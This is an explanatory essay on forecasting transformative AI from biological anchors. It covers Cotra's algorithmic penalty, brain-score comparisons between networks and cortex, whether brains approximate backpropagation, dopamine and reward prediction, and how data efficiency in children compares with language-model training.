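The solar panel has an advantage partly because a panel makes electricity, while a leaf makes material that stores energy. The World Economic Forum describes a "bionic leaf" that uses a panel's electricity to split water, then feeds the hydrogen to bacteria, which use it and carbon dioxide to make biomass or fuel. This system converts up to 3.2% of the sunlight, about three times as much as many plants do.

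To estimate the payback time, Christiano assumes that solar power costs $1 per watt to install and that electricity sells for five cents per kilowatt-hour. A panel then needs 20,000 hours of full sun to earn back its price, or 4,000 days at five hours a day. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, which is 8,000 times faster. But this comparison converts the panel's whole price, including labour and profit, into energy, and he warns that the method might overstate evolution's advantage by up to a factor of ten.

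The comparison between the chip and the brain assumes a figure for the brain's computing power. Christiano uses 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts for the brain and 5×10^13 FLOP/s on 300 watts for the V100, which makes the brain 300 times more efficient. He then reduces this by about a factor of ten, partly because the chip uses more precise numbers than a brain probably needs. Across Carlsmith's main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the unadjusted ratio would run from 3 to 30,000.

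The size of the penalty also depends on which measures we include. The six rows about performance in use average about 1.75 orders of magnitude, and the three about the cost of making the device average about 3.3. Cotra summarized the evidence as about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one.

### Where the penalty enters the forecast

The figure of 2.5 helps set the size of the model. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, centres her estimate of that size on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. She describes the increase as a modest adjustment for how sophisticated the network designs of 2020 seemed to be. The increase affects the three network anchors and the genome anchor, which together have 75% of the weight.

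Cotra reduced the penalty from 2.5 orders of magnitude to one before using it in her forecast. Astral Codex Ten explains that she combined the comparisons of devices with comparisons between existing AI systems and animals that seemed to have similar computing power. For example, AlphaStar used about as much computation when running as a honeybee's brain, and she found the two about equally impressive. That comparison suggests no penalty, and halfway between zero and 2.5 is 1.25. The two adjustments she described in the AXRP interview also come to about one order of magnitude.

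A larger model also has more parameters. Cotra estimates that a network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, and that a transformative model would need to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settles on about 30, so a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s has about 3×10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

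In the network anchors, training compute rises with roughly the square of the penalty, as it does with any change to the brain's figure. If Cotra had used the full 2.5 orders of magnitude, her model would have been about 30 times larger and would have needed about 1,000 times as much training compute. On her trends, those anchors' dates would have been about 7 to 12 years later.

### Would the penalty have been the same in 2000?

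In 2026, David Schneider-Joseph objected to the comparison in the comments on Astral Codex Ten's review of how Cotra's forecast had turned out. Cotra was trying to estimate how good AI algorithms were in 2020, but most of the devices in the comparison had little to do with algorithms. He argued that the same method would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later. *Open Thread 422* repeated the objection and asked whether everyone had missed it, though Schneider-Joseph said people had noticed the problem by 2022.

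By Christiano's figures, a Celeron processor from 2000 performed about 500 million FLOP/s on 20 watts. That is nearly four orders of magnitude fewer FLOP per joule than the V100, though he thought the real difference was closer to three. The chip comparison would therefore have looked very different in 2000. But replacing the V100 with a chip 1,000 times worse raises the average of the six rows about performance in use only from 1.75 to 2.25 orders of magnitude.

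By contrast, the rate of algorithmic progress that Cotra assumed would have cut the computation needed for a given result by two to three orders of magnitude between 2000 and 2020. Some of that gain would have come from shorter training rather than smaller models, but a penalty meant to measure the quality of algorithms should still have fallen noticeably. The half an order of magnitude in the check above comes entirely from better chips, which use less energy per operation but don't reduce the number of operations. Schneider-Joseph seems to be right on this point.

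The comparisons could be evidence about engineering in general. Christiano was struck by how consistent the gap was across very different devices, and perhaps the first useful version of almost any technology is a few orders of magnitude worse than nature. In that case, the penalty would apply to the first transformative model, whenever it arrives, rather than to the algorithms of 2020. Cotra's forecast also lowers the requirement each year to account for algorithmic progress after 2020, so it would count some of the same improvement twice.

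A reply to Schneider-Joseph's comment pointed out that Cotra had also relied on comparisons with animals. These comparisons do depend on the date, because the AI programs available in 2000 were much less impressive. But it is hard to decide what counts as equally impressive. Astral Codex Ten had asked of AlphaStar and the honeybee, "Impressive at what?" AlphaStar plays one video game, while a bee uses the same small brain to fly, find flowers, remember the way home and do everything else that keeps it alive.

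## How closely trained networks resemble the brain in what they compute

Judging whether a game-playing program is as impressive as a bee tells us little about how either works. Neuroscientists compare networks and brains more directly by giving both the same pictures or sentences and checking whether activity inside the network predicts activity in the brain. If the two processed a task in much the same way, it would be harder to defend Yudkowsky's claim that we have no reason to expect their use of computation to be similar.

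In late 2026, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf compared more than 600 vision networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people (*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*). Networks trained with more compute predicted brain activity better up to a point. Beyond that, networks with very different amounts of training compute predicted it about equally well.

### How researchers calculate a brain score

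A brain score measures how well a network's internal activity predicts activity recorded in a brain. To get one, researchers show a set of pictures to a person or an animal and record the response at many places in the brain. They may use electrodes, which pick up the firing of nearby neurons, or functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in small blocks of tissue. They then give the same pictures to a trained network and record the activity of each unit in one of its layers.

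Next they fit a linear map, which predicts the response at each place in the brain as a weighted sum of the units' activity:

predicted response = constant + (weight 1 × unit 1) + (weight 2 × unit 2) + …

Researchers choose the weights of the map from network activity to brain responses using some of the pictures, then test its predictions on the rest. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. They keep the map simple so that the predictions depend mostly on what the network computes. A more flexible map could extract almost anything from the network's activity, including information the network doesn't use.

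Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a brain never responds the same way twice. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation the recordings allow, and divide the network's correlation by it. If the ceiling is 0.32 and the network reaches 0.24, its score is 75%.

A score near 100% can therefore mean less than it seems to. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation a prediction explains, so with a ceiling of 0.32, a network with a perfect score explains only about 10% of the variation in the recordings. The score also depends on how much data researchers have to fit the map. Gokce and colleagues found that adding recordings at this step raised scores more than any change they made to the networks.

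### Better vision, but not a better match

Early evidence from vision was encouraging. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last main stage of the pathway that recognises objects, while the monkeys viewed 5,760 images of objects in eight categories, including faces, chairs and boats. The researchers also tested thousands of small networks with different designs on the same images.

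The better a network sorted the objects into categories, the better it predicted the neurons' responses. The correlation between the two was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks optimised for sorting. The best of the optimised networks predicted the responses as well as networks selected for predicting them. A larger network, which matched people on a range of recognition tasks, accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variation in the responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model.

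Yamins and colleagues calculated that their network predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than an imaginary system with perfect knowledge of every object's category would. So the network seemed to share something with the brain besides getting the categories right.

These results suggested that engineers trying only to build better vision systems would also produce better models of the visual cortex. They did for some years, but *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that the trend has reversed. On a public leaderboard, networks got better at predicting inferior temporal cortex until they could correctly label about 70% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, and explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Since then, more accurate networks have tended to predict the neurons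 less well.

Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal when they tested hundreds of networks from one software library on different recordings. Of these, 111 were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of the four, released in 2023, predicted the neurons no better than a network from 2019. Linsley's group had described this decline in an earlier paper, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023).

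The researchers' explanation is that the newer networks recognise objects by different features from those people use. They asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object, then worked out which parts most affected each network's answer. The closest network captured about half of the variation in people's choices. More accurate networks agreed with people less, partly because they relied on clues such as background textures and watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to rely on the same parts of the picture as people, the networks also predicted the activity of neurons better. Networks can therefore learn to recognise objects more as people do, but they don't need to do so to label photographs correctly.

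Gokce and colleagues find that networks' resemblance to the brain levels off as their vision improves, while Linsley and colleagues find that it declines. Gokce and colleagues average over several visual areas and eight sets of recordings, and most of their networks come from a single collection trained under controlled conditions. Linsley and colleagues look at one area and compare networks that different groups trained in different ways. These differences may explain the disagreement, though nobody has shown that they do. Either way, improving a network's vision no longer does much to make it more like a brain.

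In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), Gokce and Schrimpf found that as networks got larger, their behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates even after their internal activity had stopped becoming more brain-like.

Gokce and colleagues also tried to get past the plateau by training networks directly on brain recordings. For one network, this raised its average score from 0.529 to 0.535 and lowered its accuracy at labelling photographs from 78.3% to 76.9%. Both changes are small, but they give no sign that the network lacked something from the brain that would have helped it label photographs.

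### When a network predicts a brain as well as another brain does

Some networks now score about as high as possible on this kind of test. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision networks with functional MRI recordings of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos. With a linear map, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. Several of the top networks differed widely in design and training, so a high score could not show which of them worked most like a brain.

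The researchers therefore devised a stricter test. Activity in one visual area also predicts activity in other areas, some better than others, and the pattern is much the same from person to person. For example, V1, the first visual area of the cortex, should resemble nearby early areas more than it resembles areas that recognise whole objects. A part of a network that works like V1 should show the same pattern. For this test, Höfling and colleagues relied mainly on a second measure, which calculates how similar a system's responses to each pair of videos are, then compares the results between systems. No network reproduced the pattern as well as another human brain did, and the networks with the highest ordinary scores were often not the best at reproducing it.

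Höfling and colleagues suggest why a network could predict brain activity without working like a brain. Natural scenes are full of regularities, such as edges and textures, which any good visual system will probably learn to represent. Two systems could both represent these regularities but use them differently to recognise objects. This seems a sensible reading of the vision results, and it means a moderate brain score is weak evidence of a shared method.

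### Language models

The evidence on language is also mixed. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) examined people listening to stories in Mandarin, English or French. In all three languages, the activity of language models predicted activity across a wide network of brain regions. But neither how surprising the words were nor how far a layer compressed its information explained why some layers of a model predict the brain better than others. The paper concludes that the match is robust but is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than people had thought.

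That conclusion conflicts with the best-known interpretation of such results, which Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues gave in *The neural architecture of language* (2021). They compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings, taken while people read short passages, read single sentences or listened to stories. The best model, GPT-2 XL (the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2), scored close to 100% on both reading datasets and 32% on the stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44, while performance on other language tasks made no difference. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is also optimised for prediction.

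The low noise ceilings were already a reason for caution. They were 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20, compared with 0.82 for some recordings from monkeys' visual neurons. Another reason was that an untrained copy of GPT-2 XL, with random parameters, still scored about 51% on average. Schrimpf and colleagues thought this might mean that the network's design was somewhat brain-like even before training.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and found a simpler explanation. Brain signals change slowly, so sentences read one after the other produce similar responses whatever they mean. Earlier researchers had divided the sentences at random between fitting and testing, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used to fit the map. Feghhi and colleagues built features that recorded only which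 sentences were close together in a passage. These features contained no information about language, but they predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL did.

They then split the data by passage, so that no passage appeared in both fitting and testing. The length of each sentence and its position in the passage accounted for 98% of the untrained model's score in one experiment and all of it in another. Together with the meanings of individual words out of context, these features accounted for 81% and 90% of the trained model's score. On the stories, GPT-2 XL did no better than chance.

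This is a serious problem for the claim that GPT-2 XL explained nearly all the explainable variation in the recordings. But the datasets were small, and Feghhi and colleagues accept that a model's use of context might matter more if there were more data from each person.

Other evidence doesn't depend on those recordings. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, asked 50 people to guess each of the 5,113 words in a podcast from the words before it. On average they were right 28% of the time. The words that people predicted well were mostly the ones GPT-2 predicted well, with a correlation of 0.79. Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on their brains then listened to the podcast without being told to guess. Their brain activity carried information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before they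 heard it, even after the researchers removed the information that the previous word provided.

A later paper, *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, reports that successive layers of a language model correspond to successive moments of activity in Broca's area, a language region. Together, the two papers are fairly good evidence that brains and language models both predict upcoming words and process them in a roughly similar order, though Goldstein and colleagues say that the internal mechanisms are not the same.

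The most negative result comes from *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), which compared language models with deliberately meaningless alternatives, such as random features and model activity shifted in time. None of the 146 final comparisons passed all the tests. However, only 35 of the 414 initial comparisons had shown even a positive correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity, so the data may have been too weak to reveal much. In one dataset, even a comparison of one person's brain with another's failed a test of resemblance. Jia's result deserves less weight than Feghhi and colleagues' more detailed account of where the scores come from.

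Some evidence also suggests that the information language models share with brains is useful to the models, although brains may use it differently. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained versions of BERT, a language model from Google, to be worse at predicting brain activity. These versions still filled in missing words about as well, but they did worse on other tests of language.

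### Do all capable systems learn the same picture of the world?

If many different networks tend to learn the same thing, brains may have learned it too. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if they differ in design or learn from different kinds of data. A representation here is the pattern of activity a network produces for each input. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and extends the claim to the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

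The strength of the evidence depends on what counts as similar. One way to compare two networks is to take an item, find the items that each network represents most similarly to it, and count how many appear on both lists. Another is to compare the whole arrangement of items. Two networks might both represent wolves and foxes as the items most similar to dogs, while one places dogs closer to chairs than to trees and the other does the reverse. They would score well on the first comparison and less well on the second.

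Larger networks can also look more similar by chance, partly because they have more layers in which to find a match. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the items to remove any real correspondence and measuring how similar the networks still appeared. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), most of the increase in overall similarity disappeared after the correction. Larger networks still matched more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

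This may not settle the question, because the correction might remove a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this can happen when researchers apply the correction to the best match found across all layers, and they regard convergence in the overall arrangement as an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest hypothesis, that different networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data.

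The agreement about neighbours has survived these tests, so different networks seem to learn many of the same similarities. It's less clear how much we can learn about brains from this, because networks learn largely from text people wrote and photographs people took, and may have picked up some human ways of grouping things from that data.

### From similar solutions to similar costs

A brain score does not depend on how much computation produced the network's activity, which is a problem for forecasting. Many vision networks slide a small filter across an image to detect a pattern at every position. Doing this directly with a filter of 100 by 100 pixels and an image of 1,000 by 1,000 takes about 2×10^10 FLOP. A mathematical shortcut called the fast Fourier transform gives the same result, apart from rounding, with about 3×10^8 FLOP. The two versions would have the same brain score, though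 the direct one uses more than sixty times as much computation.

Training compute is just as hard to infer. Gokce and colleagues describe the relationship with a curve that, in its simplest form, is

S = E − A × C^(−α),

where S is the brain score, C is the training compute, E is the level at which the score stops rising, and A and α are constants that they fit to the data. Near the plateau, a tiny difference in score can correspond to an enormous difference in compute. As a made-up example, say that the gap between S and E halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. If a network's score is 0.01 below the plateau, give or take 0.005, its training compute could lie anywhere within a range of about 1,500-fold.

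The amount of training a network needs to resemble the brain also depends on its design. CORnet-S, a network modelled partly on the visual cortex, had a high brain score after very little training. Vision transformers, which have less built-in structure suited to images, scored poorly at that stage but could overtake it with much more training. We therefore can't infer how much training a network needed from how closely it resembles the brain. We can infer even less about how much the brain needed, since brains learn in other ways and start with much that evolution has provided.

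Brain scores are no better as a guide to the computation needed to run a mind. GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion parameters and performs roughly two FLOP per parameter for each word, so at three or four words a second it uses about 10^10 FLOP/s. If the brain's language network does 1% of the brain's computation, it uses 10^13 FLOP/s at Carlsmith's central estimate. GPT-2 XL gets a near-perfect brain score with a thousandth of that computation, but it is far worse than a person at language comprehension, so the score evidently misses much of what the language network does. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a machine is more efficient than the brain or simply does less.

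Brain scores are relevant to whether the brain is a useful yardstick because they help show whether evolution and engineers arrive at similar solutions because of the tasks themselves. Höfling and colleagues discuss a version of this idea, the contravariance principle, according to which harder tasks can be done in fewer ways. The early vision results fit the principle well, as does the agreement between networks about neighbours. Both are evidence against the view that brains and machines will have nothing in common. But the networks that label photographs better than people do rely on different features, so at least this task can be done well in more than one way. Even if a task had only one good solution, some ways of computing it might take more computation than others.

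To connect a network's resemblance to the brain with the computation it needs, researchers would have to measure both. They could take many networks that do the same task equally well and have similar brain scores, then shrink each one until it got worse at the task. If the smallest versions that still did the task equally well all needed about the same amount of computation, the task itself would probably determine that amount. The two existing classifiers that Carlsmith uses as examples differ about tenfold in the computation they need per picture.

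Researchers could then compare these minimums with estimates of the computation in the matching part of the brain, and repeat the comparison for the retina, several areas of the cortex and the brains of simpler animals. If the ratio were similar each time, it would be reasonable to apply it to the whole brain. A good test would be to predict how much computation a network needs to match a particular brain area before anybody has built one that does. Most of the recordings so far cover people or monkeys looking at pictures, watching short videos, or following a passage or story. Nobody has comparable recordings of the brain doing the work that matters most for transformative AI, such as a research project lasting several months.

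## How brains learn and how networks are trained

A network and a brain could represent a picture in much the same way even if they learned by very different methods. The method matters to a forecast because it largely determines how much experience a learner has to process, and that amount is the main difference between Cotra's lifetime and network anchors. Nearly all of today's large networks learn by backpropagation. Neuroscientists have good evidence about parts of the brain's learning process, but nobody knows how the whole process works.

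### Backpropagation step by step

The credit assignment problem is working out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error. Backpropagation solves it by computing the error at the output, passing it backwards through the network, and adjusting each connection according to its contribution.

Take a tiny network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is 1. The first connection multiplies it by 0.5 and the second multiplies the result by 2, so the output is 1. The right answer is 0.6, which makes the error 0.4. The shares are

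second connection: error × signal it received = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

first connection: error × strength of the second connection × signal it received = 0.4 × 2 × 1 = 0.8.

The training program then subtracts a small fraction of each share, say a tenth, from the connection's strength. The strengths become 1.98 and 0.42, and the output falls from 1 to about 0.83. In a deeper network, the program repeats the calculation layer by layer and finds every connection's share in one backward pass. If it instead changed one connection at a time to see whether the answer improved, it would have to run a network with a billion connections a billion times to get the same information.

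Neurons probably don't do exactly this. In backpropagation, a connection's share of the error depends on the strength of the connections further along, which a computer can look up. A synapse has no known way of detecting the strength of synapses further along, so the brain would need a second set of connections that ran backwards with matching strengths. It would also have to keep errors from mixing with ordinary signals. A computer does this by finishing the forward pass before it starts the backward one, but neurons don't seem to take turns. Spikes are another difficulty, because backpropagation depends on how much a slightly stronger input would change a unit's output, and a neuron either fires or doesn't. Engineers who train artificial spiking networks get round this by treating each spike as a smooth curve during the backward pass.

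Researchers have invented many learning rules that avoid these problems. But when Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) surveyed the field in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, they found that the largest networks still use backpropagation or something close to it. They think hardware is part of the reason. Current chips are good at multiplying large blocks of numbers and much worse at the scattered, local updates that brain-like rules need, so these rules might do better on other machines.

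### Evidence that the brain approximates backpropagation

The cortex has plenty of feedback connections, and one proposal is that they let it approximate backpropagation. Suppose a group of neurons first settles into a prediction, and then the actual outcome arrives and changes their activity through the feedback connections. Each synapse could treat the change as its error signal:

change in strength = (sender × receiver, after the outcome) − (sender × receiver, before it).

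If low activity counts as 1 and high activity as 2, the rule predicts a change of +3 when both neurons become more active, −3 when both become less active, and zero when they stay the same.

Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, tested this on slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. They stimulated synapses in bursts lasting a fifth of a second. Half an hour later, the synapses responded about 42% more strongly if the rate had risen from 25 to 50 pulses a second halfway through, and about 27% less strongly if it had fallen from 50 to 25. A steady rate made no significant difference, even at 50 pulses a second. The traditional rule, that neurons which fire together strengthen their connections, would predict the largest increase at that steady high rate.

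This supports the theory at the level of single synapses. But the theory is mainly about the cortex, and a slice of tissue in a dish isn't learning a task. Synapses could also follow this rule without their changes adding up to anything as accurate as backpropagation.

An experiment on live mice comes closer. In most tasks, nobody knows which neurons should become more active, so nobody can tell whether a neuron is receiving the right instructions. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by designing their own task. They chose eight to ten neurons in each mouse's cortex and split them into two groups. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The mice got a reward for reaching the target, and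 according to MIT, where the researchers worked, they learned to do so within a week.

The researchers compared activity in each neuron's cell body with activity in its dendrites, where feedback is thought to arrive. In all six mice, the dendrites of the two groups of neurons received opposite signals as the error grew or shrank. When the researchers activated cells that inhibit the dendrites, the signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn. So at least some neurons in the cortex receive signals suited to their own role, as units do in backpropagation.

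The signals were faint. A computer could use them to predict whether an attempt would succeed or fail with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The signals also tracked whether the error was rising or falling, whereas standard backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues can't yet say how much the signals change synapses and how much they only affect the neurons' activity at the time.

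Simulations can at least show whether a plausible brain circuit could learn by something like backpropagation. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated circuit in which some neurons represent the world, others carry errors, and both kinds run continuously rather than in alternating phases. The circuit closely approximates backpropagation and still learns when it has many areas, while rival models that compute errors in the dendrites failed with more than two. People, monkeys, mice and birds do have neurons that respond to a mismatch between what they expect and what they sense, but it is unknown whether these neurons are wired together like the simulated ones.

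### Evidence for a different rule

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that approximating backpropagation is the wrong goal. They imagine a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon whenever it sees a river. One day it has an ear injury, so it smells the salmon but hears nothing. Backpropagation weakens the connections that led the bear to expect the sound. Some of those connections also led it to expect the smell, so the next time it sees a river, it expects to smell salmon less strongly, even though that expectation was correct.

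In the alternative, prospective configuration, neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, given what actually happened. The synapses then change to make that activity more likely. While the bear's neurons settle, lowering their activity to correct the expected sound would also reduce the expected smell. That creates a new error, which the synapses correct in the same step.

In simulations, networks that learned this way did better than networks trained with backpropagation when they learned from one example at a time, had few examples, or switched between tasks. They also reproduced some odd results from earlier experiments. In one, people learned to push against a force whose direction depended on the colour of the background. When they felt the "blue" force once against a red background, their response to blue changed too. A network that settles first can infer the blue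 background from the force and adjust its response to blue. Backpropagation leaves that response unchanged because blue was not part of the input.

These are good reasons to take the idea seriously as an account of the brain. The engineering result is preliminary, because the simulated networks were small and learning one example at a time suits the new rule. The rule is also fairly close to backpropagation. Song and colleagues point out that it gives the same updates as backpropagation if the synapses change near the start of the settling, and Max and colleagues treat the two as closely related.

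A rule that needs fewer examples doesn't necessarily need less computation. If settling took 20 steps per example and reduced the number of examples tenfold, training would take about twice as much computation. Song and colleagues acknowledge that settling takes a lot of computation, though they cite a faster version and think analogue hardware could speed it up greatly. None of these experiments measures how much computation the brain's method would take on a task that matters for transformative AI.

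### Dopamine and reward

The closest match between brains and AI is in learning from rewards. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which release the chemical dopamine across large areas of the brain. In one task, a light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and it got a drop of juice. At first, the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If the light came on but no juice followed, their firing dropped at the moment the juice was due.

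This is very close to what temporal difference learning predicts. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this method for teaching machines in the early 1980s. It learns to predict future reward, and at each moment it calculates

prediction error = reward now + reward expected from the next moment on − reward expected until now.

If the juice is worth 1, it produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 before training, when the monkey expects nothing. After training, the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, which gives an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the juice then arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if it doesn't, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Between 55% and 80% of the recorded neurons followed this pattern. The full method also gives less weight to later rewards.

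Later work showed that these dopamine signals can cause learning. A rat that knows a light predicts food will normally learn nothing about a sound added later, because the rat already expects the food. When researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons as an expected reward arrived, the rats did learn about the added cue. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe the similarity between dopamine signals and prediction errors as probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

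Sutton and Barto based their method partly on how animals learn, so its resemblance to the brain is weaker evidence that engineers and evolution arrive at the same solutions independently. A more recent case is better evidence. Around 2017, AI researchers found that programs learned to play video games better if they predicted the whole range of possible rewards rather than just the average. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard looked for the same kind of prediction in dopamine neurons from mice and found it.

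*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* explains that the neurons differed in how large a reward had to be before they responded to it as better than expected. Those that reacted more strongly to better-than-expected rewards than to worse-than-expected ones also had a higher threshold, as the theory predicts, and one could reconstruct the range of rewards from all the neurons together. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in part of the frontal cortex of primates. In this case, engineers had a method before neuroscientists found something like it in the brain.

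Several findings conflict with the simple account of dopamine. Dopamine neurons that connect to different regions behave differently, and many don't signal reward errors. In some tasks, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, though a small change to the theory can explain this. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* describes evidence that dopamine also tracks predictions about sights and sounds that have no value to the animal. In one part of the striatum, a region involved in habits and actions, dopamine seems to reflect an error based on only some of what the animal knows, according to *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*. Dudhabhate and Costa note that the simple theory works best in tasks that a simple learner could solve.

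Even if the reward prediction error account of dopamine were entirely right, we would learn little from it about how much computation training takes. Dopamine carries much the same signal to large groups of neurons, indicating whether things went better or worse than expected. The hard part of learning is working out which of billions of synapses should change, and a reward error alone doesn't solve that.

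### How much data a child needs

Children learn to talk from fewer than 100 million words, about the number they encounter by age 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. That is perhaps 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times as many as a child encounters by 13.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Qwen3 also learned over a hundred languages, programming and a good deal of medicine and law. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, is a better test. Entrants train language models on 10 million or 100 million words, much of it speech to children and other simple language. In the first year, the best entries scored higher on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly covered grammar and fairly simple language understanding. So a network can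 learn much of a language's structure from about as many words as a child hears, but it doesn't gain a 13-year-old's general competence from them.

Children also have other sources of information. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each of the million nerve fibres in each eye carries about one byte a second, the eyes have sent the brain roughly 10^14 bytes in that time, about as much as all the text used to train Qwen3. Much of this is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next, and blind children learn to talk without any of it. In the second BabyLM challenge, no entry that used pictures did better than the organisers' baseline models. Children can also act on the world and see what happens, and other people respond to them, which is probably more useful than watching.

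The gap is much smaller if we count computation instead of words. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 4×10^23 FLOP in 13 years. The largest Qwen3 model uses about 22 billion parameters for each token, so training it took about 5×10^24 FLOP, or about 12 times the brain's total. For each word the child comes across, the brain performs roughly 20,000 times as much computation as the model does per word in training, though most of the brain's computation goes to seeing, moving and other activities.

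Data and computation can also partly replace each other. In the second BabyLM challenge, entries that used more computation on the same amount of text tended to do better. The brain may need few words partly because it does a lot of computation on each one. If so, the brain's ability to learn from little data is weaker evidence than it seems that training with a brain-like method would require little computation.

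### What evolution had already learned

A child also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in 2019 that most of what animals do doesn't come from clever learning during their lives. Spiders can hunt soon after they hatch, and a foal can walk within hours of birth. He thought animals learn quickly because their brains are wired at birth to learn the right things, and that training an artificial network is more like evolution than growing up.

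This affects what we should compare with a network's training. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), the neuroscientist Leo Kozachkov said researchers disagree about whether energy comparisons should count one lifetime or hundreds of millions of years of evolution. In Cotra's forecast, the same choice changes the median estimate of training compute by 13 orders of magnitude.

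Zador's argument makes the lifetime figure look too low, but it doesn't imply that developers must match all of evolution's computation. The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, a limit he calls the genomic bottleneck, so it encodes rules for growing them. If those rules are compact, engineers might find equivalent ones without repeating evolution's whole search. They would have to find them only once, since every later model could start from the same design.

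Some human abilities are also too recent for evolution to have shaped them much directly. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years and designing computer chips for less than 70, yet a student can learn chip design in a few years. Evolution must have supplied something that helps with tasks our ancestors never faced, perhaps a good general learning method or a good set of starting assumptions about objects, causes and other people.

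Byrnes, who criticised Cannell's account of chip wiring, thinks it is mainly the learning method. In his view, more than nine-tenths of the brain, including the cortex, starts life with nothing useful in it and learns everything from experience. Older parts, such as the brainstem and hypothalamus, supply instincts and rewards. Those parts might explain the early walking of Zador's foals, but he and Zador disagree about how much is built into the cortex at birth.

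Byrnes thinks AI researchers haven't yet found the brain's method, that large language models won't lead to it, and that the method will need far less computation than current training. He estimates that a single high-end gaming computer from 2023 would probably be enough to run a mind at human speed. Such a machine performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so 32 years of experience would take about 10^23 FLOP. Google used 25 times as much to train PaLM in 2022.

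The main evidence for this view is that people learn a lot from little experience, and that the cortex looks fairly similar throughout though its parts do very different jobs. But nobody has built such a learner, and the brain-like rules that researchers have tested at small scale don't come close to the savings he expects. If he is right, the brain is an excellent guide to how much computation AI ultimately needs, but it is of little use for predicting when AI will arrive, because developers already have enough computation and the date depends on when somebody discovers the method.

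### Does AI need to learn as efficiently as people?

The data gap also supports one of the better arguments that transformative AI is far off. Kokotajlo, drawing on an argument of Cotra's, presents it as the example that could pass his test for a missing feature. Plenty of data exists for jobs such as driving lorries or working in a call centre, but AI that did only those jobs wouldn't be transformative. Transformative AI would have to do things like run companies, lead armies, design chips and write papers on AI theory. A slow learner would make many expensive mistakes in such jobs, and the world might have changed by the time it had enough experience.

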